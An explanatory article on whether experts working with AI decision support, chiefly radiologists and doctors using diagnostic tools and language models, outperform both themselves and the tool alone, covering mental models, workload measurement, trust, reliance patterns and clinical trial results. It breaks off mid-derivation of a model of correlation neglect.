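# How experts' mental models, workload and trust shape what they gain from AI decision support

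## What do complementarity, mental models, workload and trust mean?

AI decision support is software that advises a person on a case and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors use it to read scans, and similar software advises people in law, finance and industry. An accurate tool often makes its users more accurate, but sometimes it makes them less accurate. The size and direction of the effect depend on what users believe about the tool, how much other work they have to attend to, and how far they trust the advice.

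A radiologist is reading a chest X-ray. A program has drawn a box around a pale spot in the left lung, marking it as a possible tumour. She had taken the spot for a blood vessel and must now decide whether to change her report.

The program is a *diagnostic tool*, which means it reports a hidden condition, as does software that infers an engine fault from vibration. The radiologist is the *operator*, the person who receives the tool's output and makes the decision. The tool drew the box because its score for the spot passed a limit called the *operating threshold*. A hospital that lowers the threshold misses fewer tumours but gets more false alarms. Some tools also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong or unhelpful, which is called *abstention*.

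### Complementarity and augmentation

Suppose that, over 1,000 scans, the radiologist alone is right on 760 (76%), the tool alone on 800 (80%), and the radiologist with the tool on 780 (78%). The tool has helped her with 20 scans. That is *augmentation*: the expert with the tool beats the expert alone. But a hospital that cared only about accuracy would have done better still to let the tool decide by itself. *Complementarity* asks for more, namely that the pair beat both the expert alone and the tool alone, which here means at least 801 correct scans. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition in terms of error, or loss (L):

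L(pair) < min{L(expert), L(tool)}

In the example the pair's error rate is 0.22, and the smaller of the other two is 0.20, so the condition fails.

The distinction matters because many studies compare the pair only with the unaided human. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call the two outcomes "human augmentation" and "human-AI synergy", the second being another term for complementarity. The invented figures above are fairly typical, since the average pair in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continuously updated meta-analysis, outperforms the unaided human but not the better of the two partners.

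Complementarity is still a narrow standard. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an expert and a tool that both perform badly can meet it by performing less badly together. No one can observe it at the moment of decision, because calculating it requires the true answers. The formula also leaves out the long deliberation and constant checking that the extra accuracy may require.

Asking both the radiologist and the tool can improve accuracy only if their answers sometimes differ. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces these differences to two sources. One is *information asymmetry*. The tool has only the X-ray image, while the radiologist can also read the patient's record or talk to the patient. An AI can also have information that the person lacks. For example, a driving assistant may use laser sensors whose readings the driver never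 sees.

The other source is *capability asymmetry*, where the person and the AI have the same information but process it differently. An AI model typically needs many training examples, but it can detect variations too slight for a person to notice. A person can learn a task from a few trials and already has a general understanding of how bodies and objects behave. One source may last longer than the other. For example, giving the tool access to the patient's record may improve the tool but also remove one of the radiologist's reasons for disagreeing with it.

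Both asymmetries only make a gain possible. To achieve it, the radiologist has to choose correctly, for each scan, when to contribute her own judgement and when to defer to the AI.

### Mental models

To use an AI tool well, a radiologist needs some idea of when it errs. A *mental model* is a simplified internal picture that a person uses to explain and predict how something behaves. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote of "small scale models" of the world, and Philip Johnson-Laird later developed it. In decision support, the term usually means the operator's beliefs about what the tool does well and when it goes wrong. The line between the cases the tool gets right and those it gets wrong is its *error boundary*. For instance, a radiologist might believe that her tool is good at finding isolated spots and poor where ribs overlap. If she is right, she knows which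 of its results to check again.

Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that the radiologist needs a mental model of the domain (lungs, tumours and how an X-ray represents them), another of how the tool processes information, and a sense of where her own abilities and the tool's complete each other, which they call complementarity-awareness. Older, rule-based software was easier to understand, because its rules were based on knowledge its users already had. A neural network's logic is opaque, and even a doctor who knows a great deal about lungs can't infer from that knowledge how the network arrived at its score.

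Mental models also change with experience, though not always for the better. People interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe, so a radiologist who thinks the tool is infallible may explain away its first few mistakes.

### Workload and how researchers measure it

*Workload*, or cognitive load, is the demand that a task, such as checking a box on a scan, makes on a person's limited attention and memory. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes it more broadly, as the burden that getting the job done places on the human operator.

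Hart was one of the developers of the NASA-TLX, which began in aviation and became a standard workload questionnaire. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. According to NASA's manual, the person rates each on a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a score from 0 to 100. The person also picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the task's workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

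Suppose the radiologist rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Her workload is (400 + 280 + 180 + 80 + 30 + 0) / 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, here about 48. Hart looked at 29 studies that compared the two versions and found the simpler one sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same. Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". The questionnaire has no agreed "redline" above which workload is too high, and Hart doubted that there would be one soon.

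Ratings depend on self-knowledge, and collecting them interrupts the work. A *second task* avoids the need for self-knowledge. While she reads scans, the radiologist also presses a key whenever she hears a tone. If the scans absorb most of her attention, she responds late or not at all. However, the second task adds to the load that the researcher wants to measure. Speed and accuracy on the main task are also weak signs of workload, because people can keep performing well for a while by putting themselves under great strain.

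The pupil also widens with mental effort. The usual measure is the change from a resting baseline, divided by that baseline, so a pupil that goes from 3.0 to 3.3 millimetres has widened by 10%. Light also changes pupil size, so *Cognition in the cockpit* (2025), a study of pilots in a simulator, took its baseline from the last ten seconds of each task, when the screen lighting was the same. *Radiology AI Lab* (2025) applied the method to scan reading in a preliminary test with four readers, who worked through 32 chest scans with and without a tool's annotations.

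Pupil size is an ambiguous signal, however. General arousal also changes it, as *Associations Between Eye-Movement Patterns, Pupil Dynamics, and the Interpretation* (2026) acknowledges in its study of dental students reading a radiograph. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (2026) found that pupils widened most at moderate difficulty when people played the video game Pong. A small pupil may therefore mean that a task is easy, or that it is so hard that the player has stopped trying. It is safest to use pupil size alongside a questionnaire or a second task.

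### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trusting a tool from following its advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define *trust* as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is behaviour, in this case following the tool's advice. Beliefs shape trust, and trust shapes what the operator intends to do, but the operator can act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who trusts a tool may have no time to consult it.

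Concern about reliance is older than modern AI. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished *misuse*, which is relying on automation too much, from *disuse*, which is neglecting it. They also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

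Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the condition being detected is rare. Suppose that 10 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, and that a tool flags 90% of these but also 10% of the healthy scans. It raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Only one alarm in twelve is correct, so an operator has some reason to start ignoring them.

As a remedy, Lee and See proposed *calibrated trust*, which matches what the automation can do, rather than simply more trust. They also defined *resolution*, which is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. With good resolution, a large difference in reliability produces a large difference in trust. Their other refinement, *specificity*, is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A radiologist might have the same moderate trust in a tool's marks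 for collapsed lungs, which it detects well, and for small tumours, which it detects badly. Her trust would roughly match the tool's average performance, but she would trust it too little on collapsed lungs and too much on small tumours.

### Eight reliance patterns

*Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is right. To count them, researchers need to know what the operator thought before seeing the advice. In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) sorted the possible cases into *reliance patterns*. Each pattern is a three-digit code for the operator's first judgement, the tool's advice and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The names in the table come from *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026). The counts are invented to fit the example of the 1,000 scans.

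| Pattern | What happened | Published name | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and the operator stayed wrong | detrimental reliance | 60 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the operator ended up right | beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| 010 | The operator was wrong and rejected right advice | detrimental self-reliance | 110 |
| 011 | The operator was wrong and accepted right advice | beneficial over-reliance | 70 |
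| 100 | The operator was right and gave way to wrong advice | detrimental over-reliance | 50 |
| 101 | The operator was right and resisted wrong advice | beneficial self-reliance | 90 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the operator ended up wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| 111 | Both were right, and the operator stayed right | beneficial reliance | 620 |

The published names can be confusing because "over-reliance" covers every case in which the operator gives up her first opinion, even pattern 011, where doing so was correct. Patterns 001 and 110 are also odd because, on a yes-or-no question, they occur only if the operator abandons an answer on which she and the tool agreed.

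The radiologist gained 20 correct scans because the tool's advice led her to correct 70 wrong judgements and abandon 50 right ones. When she was wrong and the tool right, she took the advice in 70 of 180 cases, or 39%. When she was right and the tool wrong, she kept her own answer in 90 of 140, or 64%. Her larger fault is under-reliance, which a count of how often she agreed with the tool would not reveal. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives formal conditions for complementarity from the same eight patterns.

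Pattern 100 indicates *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a study of hiring, gives a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two errors. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong instruction, as when the radiologist reports a tumour because of a mistaken box. In an error of omission, the operator overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it. The table may not capture errors of omission, because if the tool's marks are on the screen from the start, the radiologist never forms an independent first judgement, and nobody can tell whether she would have found the tumour without them.

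### How the three influences act on each other

Mental models, workload and trust are distinct, but they affect each other. An operator who understands where a tool fails has reason to trust it on some cases and doubt it on others. High trust can also keep a poor mental model in place, because a radiologist who rarely checks the tool rarely catches its errors and so never learns where it fails.

Workload can increase or decrease reliance on AI advice. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that vigilance declines under fatigue and cognitive load, so a tired radiologist may accept a box that she would have questioned in the morning. But if the advice takes effort to open and interpret, she may ignore it. Her trust in the tool need not have changed in either case. The tool can also add to her workload, since she has to examine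 every false alarm. Parasuraman and Riley already thought that such interactions, together with large differences between individuals, made it difficult to predict whether people would use automation.

We therefore can't tell the cause of a reliance pattern from the pattern alone. Fifty spoiled judgements could come from a false belief about the tool's strengths, from having too many scans to read or from too much faith in software generally. A lesson on the tool's weak spots might correct the false belief, but it would probably do little for a radiologist who has no time to apply it.

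## How often does an expert with a tool beat both?

An expert with a tool outperforms both the unaided expert and the tool alone (complementarity) less often than they outperform the unaided expert (augmentation). The main evidence is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis of many experiments.

The researchers searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept only those that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. Those 74 covered 106 experiments and gave 370 comparisons, because many experiments tested several versions of a tool or measured performance in more than one way.

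The tasks ranged from detecting fake hotel reviews to classifying images, so Vaccaro and colleagues put every result on a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (pair's average − better partner's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person, and a correction adjusts for small samples. If radiologists with a tool average 78%, the tool alone scores 80%, and the standard deviation is 8 points, then g is −2/8, or −0.25. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

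Across all 370 comparisons, the average g was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Measured against the human alone, it was +0.64, but this may be too high because there were signs that journals favour studies in which the AI helps people. There were no such signs for the first figure.

Results varied widely around the average. The human and AI together beat either one alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on a decision task. They usually did so when the human alone was better than the AI (g = 0.46). In two-thirds of the comparisons the AI was better, and the pair then usually did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

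The kind of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when they chose between options or estimated a number (−0.27), and seemed to do better when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). Only 34 comparisons involved creation, however, and that gain could be due to chance. Diagnosis is a decision task, so −0.27 is the relevant figure. Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its advice or showed its confidence, or whether the participants were experts.

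### Why a pair can gain on the human and lose to the tool

The radiologist in the earlier example disagreed with the tool on 320 of her 1,000 scans. The tool was right on 180 of these, and her initial answer was right on the other 140. Her final answer was right on 160, which is what she could have expected from tossing a coin to choose between the two answers. Tossing a coin would have improved on her initial answers because she would have adopted the tool's answer about half the time, and the tool was right more often than she was on these scans.

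In general, a person who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin can expect an accuracy halfway between her own (h) and the tool's (a):

expected accuracy = (h + a) / 2

Performance halfway between the operator's and the tool's is better than the weaker of the two and worse than the stronger. An operator can therefore gain from a superior tool without knowing anything about where it fails. To beat the tool as well, she has to prevent more errors than she causes when she rejects its advice. The radiologist did not, because only 90 of her 200 rejections were right.

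In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, people with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone on photographs of birds, but not on fake hotel reviews. The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks, which used the same interface and pool of participants. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, which is above the 64% midpoint between people alone and the AI, but below the AI. On the bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%.

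Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. People's errors may instead have overlapped less with the AI's on the bird task, which would have given them more to gain from working together.

Choosing a weaker tool to achieve complementarity would also be a mistake. People improved more on their unaided performance when the AI was the stronger partner (0.74) than when it was the weaker one (0.40). The pair fell short of a strong AI because the AI's performance alone was already high.

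In more than 95% of these systems, the AI gave advice and the human made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model estimated how confident a person would be about each image, classified the images on which its own confidence was higher, and passed the rest to the person. The combination scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI. In the third, people edited AI-written summaries, and the results were worse than those people wrote unaided. Three experiments are too few to show whether dividing the work is better than giving advice, but the gains in the first two are larger than those from most advice-giving tools.

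### Healthcare studies

Many participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 52 studies from healthcare alone. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026), it found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results similarly and adds that the effects varied with the clinicians' expertise. In the broader meta-analysis, by contrast, expertise made no difference.

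Liu and colleagues also found that simultaneous review, in which clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment, worked better than a sequential hand-off. This slightly complicates research, because measuring reliance patterns requires a first judgement made without the advice.

The medical literature can easily give a rosier impression. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, and 121 reported benefits. But only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 could show that clinicians did better with AI (augmentation), but not that clinicians with AI did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone (complementarity).

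### Trials of doctors with language models

Since 2024, several randomized trials have given doctors a *large language model* (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and also tested the model alone. The first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no significant benefit from giving doctors access to an LLM. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and graders scored their reasoning. Doctors with the LLM scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided doctors.

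One suggested explanation was that the doctors did not know how to question the model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) therefore tested doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use it. These doctors scored far higher than colleagues with conventional resources, but 11.5 points below the model. The researchers' university, LUMS, identifies the model as GPT-4o.

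Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, changed the procedure instead. Doctors pasted each case into a customised GPT-4. One group saw its opinion first, while the other answered first and then had the model compare the two opinions and comment on where they differed. The order made no significant difference to the overall score, although doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

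In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), the participants were mostly kidney specialists. They diagnosed difficult cases on their own, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, without having to prompt it, and could revise their answers.

The table compares the four trials. Its last column shows the average of the expert's and the tool's solo scores. On right-or-wrong questions, this is the score expected from choosing between their answers by coin toss. It is only a rough guide here because three of the trials used graded scores.

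| Trial | Participants | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 76% | about 90% | 82% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 58 | 43% | 71% | about 83% | 63% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% | 81% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 | 37% | 58% | 77% | 57% |

The AI alone has the highest score in every row. Doctors with unstructured access finished well below the halfway mark, while those with training or a structured procedure finished above it. This is only weak evidence that such preparation helps, because there are just four trials and they used different cases and scoring methods. The trial by Everett and colleagues came closest to parity, since the difference between the assisted doctors and the AI was not statistically significant. But they graded only 30 of the AI's answers, and their abstract gives its score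 as 90% where the results section has 87%, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

The nephrology trial best shows why doctors fall short. Participants first gave a wrong answer when GPT-5's suggestion was right 178 times, and they corrected 85 of those answers (48%). Of the 69 first answers that were right, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Almost all of the loss therefore came from under-reliance. Poor prompting can't explain it, because the right answer was already on the screen.

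However, getting doctors to accept more advice may also lead them to accept more wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an LLM. When the advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted right advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

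Radiologists show a similar gap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 of them 20 cases with images. Neither a bare diagnosis from GPT-4 nor a list of five possible diagnoses significantly improved accuracy. A step-by-step explanation raised it by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. Part of this gain may reflect better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

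Pooling such trials has added little so far. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies but could combine only two on diagnostic accuracy. Their estimate of the benefit was too imprecise to rule out either a drastic loss or a thirtyfold gain.

### Results from clinical practice

Researchers at Northwell Health, a large American health system, tested software that looks for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. According to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), they ran it on 3,856 scans that radiologists had read in their normal work. The software found 84.6% of the aneurysms, and the radiologists found 71.8%. But when the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the software. The software found 55 aneurysms that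 the radiologists had not reported, which would have increased their detections by 39%.

These percentages fit a total of about 195 aneurysms, of which the radiologists found 140 and the software 165. The radiologists would then have found about 30 that the software missed, which makes complementarity possible. But the radiologists' 140 and the 55 that only the software found already add up to 195, so the total appears to leave out any aneurysm that both missed, and both detection rates are probably too high.

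More importantly, the radiologists never saw the software's results. The 39% is what they would gain if they accepted all 55 correct alarms, which they would have to pick out from roughly 46 false ones. It is uncertain whether they would. A 2026 conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, describes an experiment with 227 radiologists in which the AI outperformed most of them. The radiologists gave the AI's results too little weight, and seeing the results did not improve their accuracy on average.

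The same caution applies to some apparent examples of complementarity. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* (2026), senior doctors combined with AI reached 98.1%, against 96.8% for the doctors alone and about 97% for the AI alone. The combined figure came from a formula that averaged each doctor's confidence with the AI's score, not from doctors taking the AI's advice. The result suggests that the doctors' confidence and the AI's scores contain different information, but the test used only 100 cases, so one percentage point is about one case.

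In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics in which clinicians did see the advice. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an LLM. Expert reviewers judged that officers with the LLM more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but their patients did not do measurably better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the LLM and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result slightly favoured the LLM but was not statistically significant. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

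The officers also left much of the advice unused. A panel examined 1,000 cases in which the LLM had raised its most serious type of alert, and rated 92% of the LLM's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284. The trial had no AI-alone group, so it can't show whether the officers with the LLM did better or worse than the LLM alone would have.

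### How far the averages apply

The systems in the 2024 meta-analysis are old by the standards of 2026, and the simplest did worst. For "shallow" models, which are simpler than neural networks with many layers, g was −0.59, and for deep neural networks it was −0.02. A g of zero means that the pair only equals the better partner. The yearly average rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, although the 2023 figure is not distinguishable from zero. The reason for this apparent improvement is unclear, but a change in the choice of tasks could account for some of it, because results were also much better for images (0.07) than for purely numerical data (−1.08).

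Most experiments were also short. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues completed about four cases each, which gave them little chance to learn where the AI fails. A single session can't show whether a radiologist who uses one tool for a year would develop a better mental model of it or stop checking it.

Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a hospital may reasonably keep a doctor involved if she prevents a few disastrous errors, even if the number of minor errors rises. Where law or ethics requires a human to decide, augmentation is the more useful measure.

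The first trial found that LLMs gave doctors almost no gain, but the newer nephrology and Pakistani trials found gains of 20 points or more. In the nephrology trial, rejecting correct advice hurt doctors' performance far more than accepting wrong advice did, so warnings about automation bias would have addressed the smaller problem.

AI keeps improving, which makes it harder for an expert using it to outperform the AI alone. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that a new system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Suppose a tool is right on 70 cases in 100, and a doctor corrects half of its 30 errors. She can reject up to 14 of its 70 right answers and still beat it. If the tool is right on 90 cases and she again corrects half of its errors, she can reject only 4 of its right answers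 and still beat it.

Doctors may compare better with LLMs outside the laboratory. Written cases give tidy information about a single illness and leave out much of what a doctor can learn by examining or talking to a patient. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,609 studies. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, LLMs outperformed people in only a third of the direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. But those studies ended in September 2025, so they don't cover the strongest current models.

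## What has to happen, case by case, for the pair to win?

Complementarity, in which the pair outperforms both the radiologist alone and the tool alone, depends mainly on how the radiologist settles her disagreements with the tool. Counting those disagreements by outcome shows whether the pair achieves it.

### The correction conditions

Campagner and colleagues derive their conditions from the reliance patterns, starting with an operator who never overturns an answer that she and the tool share. Patterns 001 and 110 then never occur. The tool is right in patterns 010, 011 and 111, and the pair is right in 011, 101 and 111. Subtracting one total from the other leaves

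pair − tool = n(101) − n(010)

where n(101) is the number of cases with pattern 101 and the left side is the difference in right answers. The operator's first judgement is right in 100, 101 and 111, so

pair − operator = n(011) − n(100)

Complementarity requires the pair to beat both the tool and the unaided operator. The pair beats the tool if the operator resists wrong advice more often than she rejects right advice, which Campagner and colleagues call *human correction*. It beats the unaided operator if she accepts right advice more often than she gives way to wrong advice, which they call *algorithmic correction*.

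In the 1,000-scan example, human correction fails (90 against 110) but algorithmic correction holds (70 against 50), so the radiologist achieves only augmentation. In practice it is enough to check whether the pair beats its more accurate member, because it then beats the other too.

Operators do sometimes overturn a shared answer, perhaps because a second look changes their minds. Each such change adds a right answer (001) or loses one (110), whichever partner the pair is up against. The full conditions are therefore

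n(101) − n(010) > n(110) − n(001)

n(011) − n(100) > n(110) − n(001)

These identities are true by definition, whatever the operator was thinking, so they can't explain why she followed the tool on one scan and not on another.

An operator who usually responds well to advice can still fail to achieve complementarity. Suppose that she and the tool disagree on 140 scans, and that the tool is right on 100 of them. She accepts 60 of the 100 right answers and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones, so she usually makes the better choice in both situations. But she corrects only 30 of the tool's errors while overriding 40 of its right answers, so the pair gets 10 fewer scans right than the tool would alone.

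### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven sets of diagnoses. In each, clinicians gave an answer, saw a tool's advice and then gave a final answer. Five of the studies used a simulated tool, while the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real ones.

*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) has the largest dataset. Twenty-one endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, judged 504 video clips of abnormal growths in the bowel. Alone, the endoscopists were right 77% of the time and the tool 73%. Together, they were right 80% of the time. The endoscopists accepted right advice 827 times and rejected it 251 times. They resisted wrong advice 954 times and gave way to it 540 times.

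Both simple conditions hold. However, the endoscopists also changed answers they shared with the tool, 245 times for the better and 173 times for the worse, so the full conditions are the proper check. These also hold, and out of 10,580 answers, the pair got 775 more right than the tool and 359 more than the endoscopists alone.

The table gives accuracy for all seven datasets. The last two columns, calculated from the published pattern counts, cover only cases where one partner was right and the other was wrong.

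| Task | Clinicians | Tool | Together | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46 of 284 (16%) | 202 of 223 (91%) |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) | 71 of 83 (86%) |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 376 of 1,025 (37%) | 410 of 485 (85%) |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 184 of 534 (34%) | 336 of 397 (85%) |
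| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 174 of 519 (34%) | 494 of 635 (78%) |
| Colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 827 of 1,078 (77%) | 954 of 1,494 (64%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 38 of 47 (81%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

Three of the seven pairs, those for colitis, colorectal growths and spinal X-rays, achieved complementarity. In these three, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the tool. In the other four, the tool was more accurate, which matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found across many more experiments. Augmentation occurred in every dataset.

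Some published counts don't match the stated numbers of readers and cases. Twelve radiologists reading 120 MRI cases would make 1,440 decisions, but the counts add up to 1,548. The ECG total is twice the expected number, and the X-ray total is more than three times the expected number. Some margins are also small. For small-bowel lesions, the pair trailed the tool by 21 answers in 4,480, which could easily be chance.

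### Is there a dominance trap?

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap". They suggest that a tool that is clearly better than its users discourages them from correcting its mistakes. The users then rely on it too heavily, and the pair loses what the human could have added.

The studies' own counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures relied too little on their tools, since they seldom accepted wrong advice and far more often rejected right advice. The MRI readers accepted wrong advice 21 times and rejected right advice 238 times. In the other three failures, rejections of right advice outnumbered acceptances of wrong advice by between six and nine to one. All four groups rejected at least 85% of the wrong advice, a higher share than in two of the three successes. The endoscopists judging colorectal growths accepted more than a third of the wrong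 advice and still beat the tool, because they also accepted most of the right advice.

Under-reliance was the main fault in the four failures. Most of these pairs would not have beaten the tool even if the experts had rejected all of its wrong advice. Doing so would have given the MRI readers 21 more right answers, but they were 46 behind the tool. It would also have been too little in the ECG and bleeding datasets, and was enough only for small-bowel lesions. The MRI pair would have beaten the tool if the radiologists had accepted right advice 47 more times. They overruled the tool 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases, slightly less than half.

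A strong tool does make complementarity harder to reach, but this is a matter of arithmetic, since it leaves the operator fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If she accepts a share *r* of the right advice and resists a share *k* of the wrong advice, and never overturns a shared answer, the pair beats the tool only when

k × (cases where only she is right) > (1 − r) × (cases where only the tool is right)

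In the datasets on small-bowel lesions and colitis, clinicians accepted right advice at the same rate, about 34%. They resisted wrong advice more often on small-bowel lesions (85%) than on colitis (78%), yet only the colitis pair beat its tool. It did so because there were more colitis cases where only the clinicians were right (635) than where only the tool was (519). On small-bowel lesions, the counts were 397 and 534. If the colitis clinicians had resisted wrong advice as often as the small-bowel group did, their pair would have beaten the tool by even more.

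These studies may exaggerate under-reliance because the clinicians had to give an answer before seeing the advice, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. Over-reliance could still occur in ordinary practice, where the tool's marks may be on the screen from the start, but these seven datasets are not evidence for it.

The choice of remedy depends on whether people rely on advice too much or too little. One remedy Campagner and colleagues recommend is to make using advice slower and more effortful, so that people think before accepting it. That suits people who rely on advice too much, but it might have made the MRI readers do worse, because they already rejected five out of every six pieces of correct advice when their own reading was wrong.

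### When the tool repeats what the operator already knows

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models how an operator reaches her final answer. In the model, she can go wrong in two ways: by giving the tool's advice the wrong weight, and by treating it as an independent second opinion when it largely repeats evidence she has already used.

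Suppose that the evidence on a scan consists of separate cues, such as the blurred edge of a spot or its position in the lung. Each cue points towards a tumour or away from it, with some random error. The radiologist adds up the cues she has noticed and reports a tumour if the total is positive. Her *capability* is the number of cues she sees multiplied by how informative each one is. The tool does the same with its own cues. For either of them alone,

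accuracy = Φ(√(capability / 2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 1 gives about 84%. An operator with a capability of 1 is right 76.0% of the time.

*Overlap* (λ) is the share of the tool's cues that the operator already has. If λ is 0.9, only a tenth of the tool's evidence is new to her. An ideal operator would discount the advice accordingly. Kong and colleagues represent how fully the actual operator does this with a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means she neglects the overlap completely.

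The remaining quantity is the *trust weight*, w, by which she multiplies the tool's evidence before adding it to her own. A weight of 1 leaves the tool's evidence unchanged, and a weight of 0.5 halves it. Lee and See would class this weight as reliance rather than trust, because it describes what she does with the advice.

For an operator with capability H who neglects the overlap completely, and a tool with capability T,

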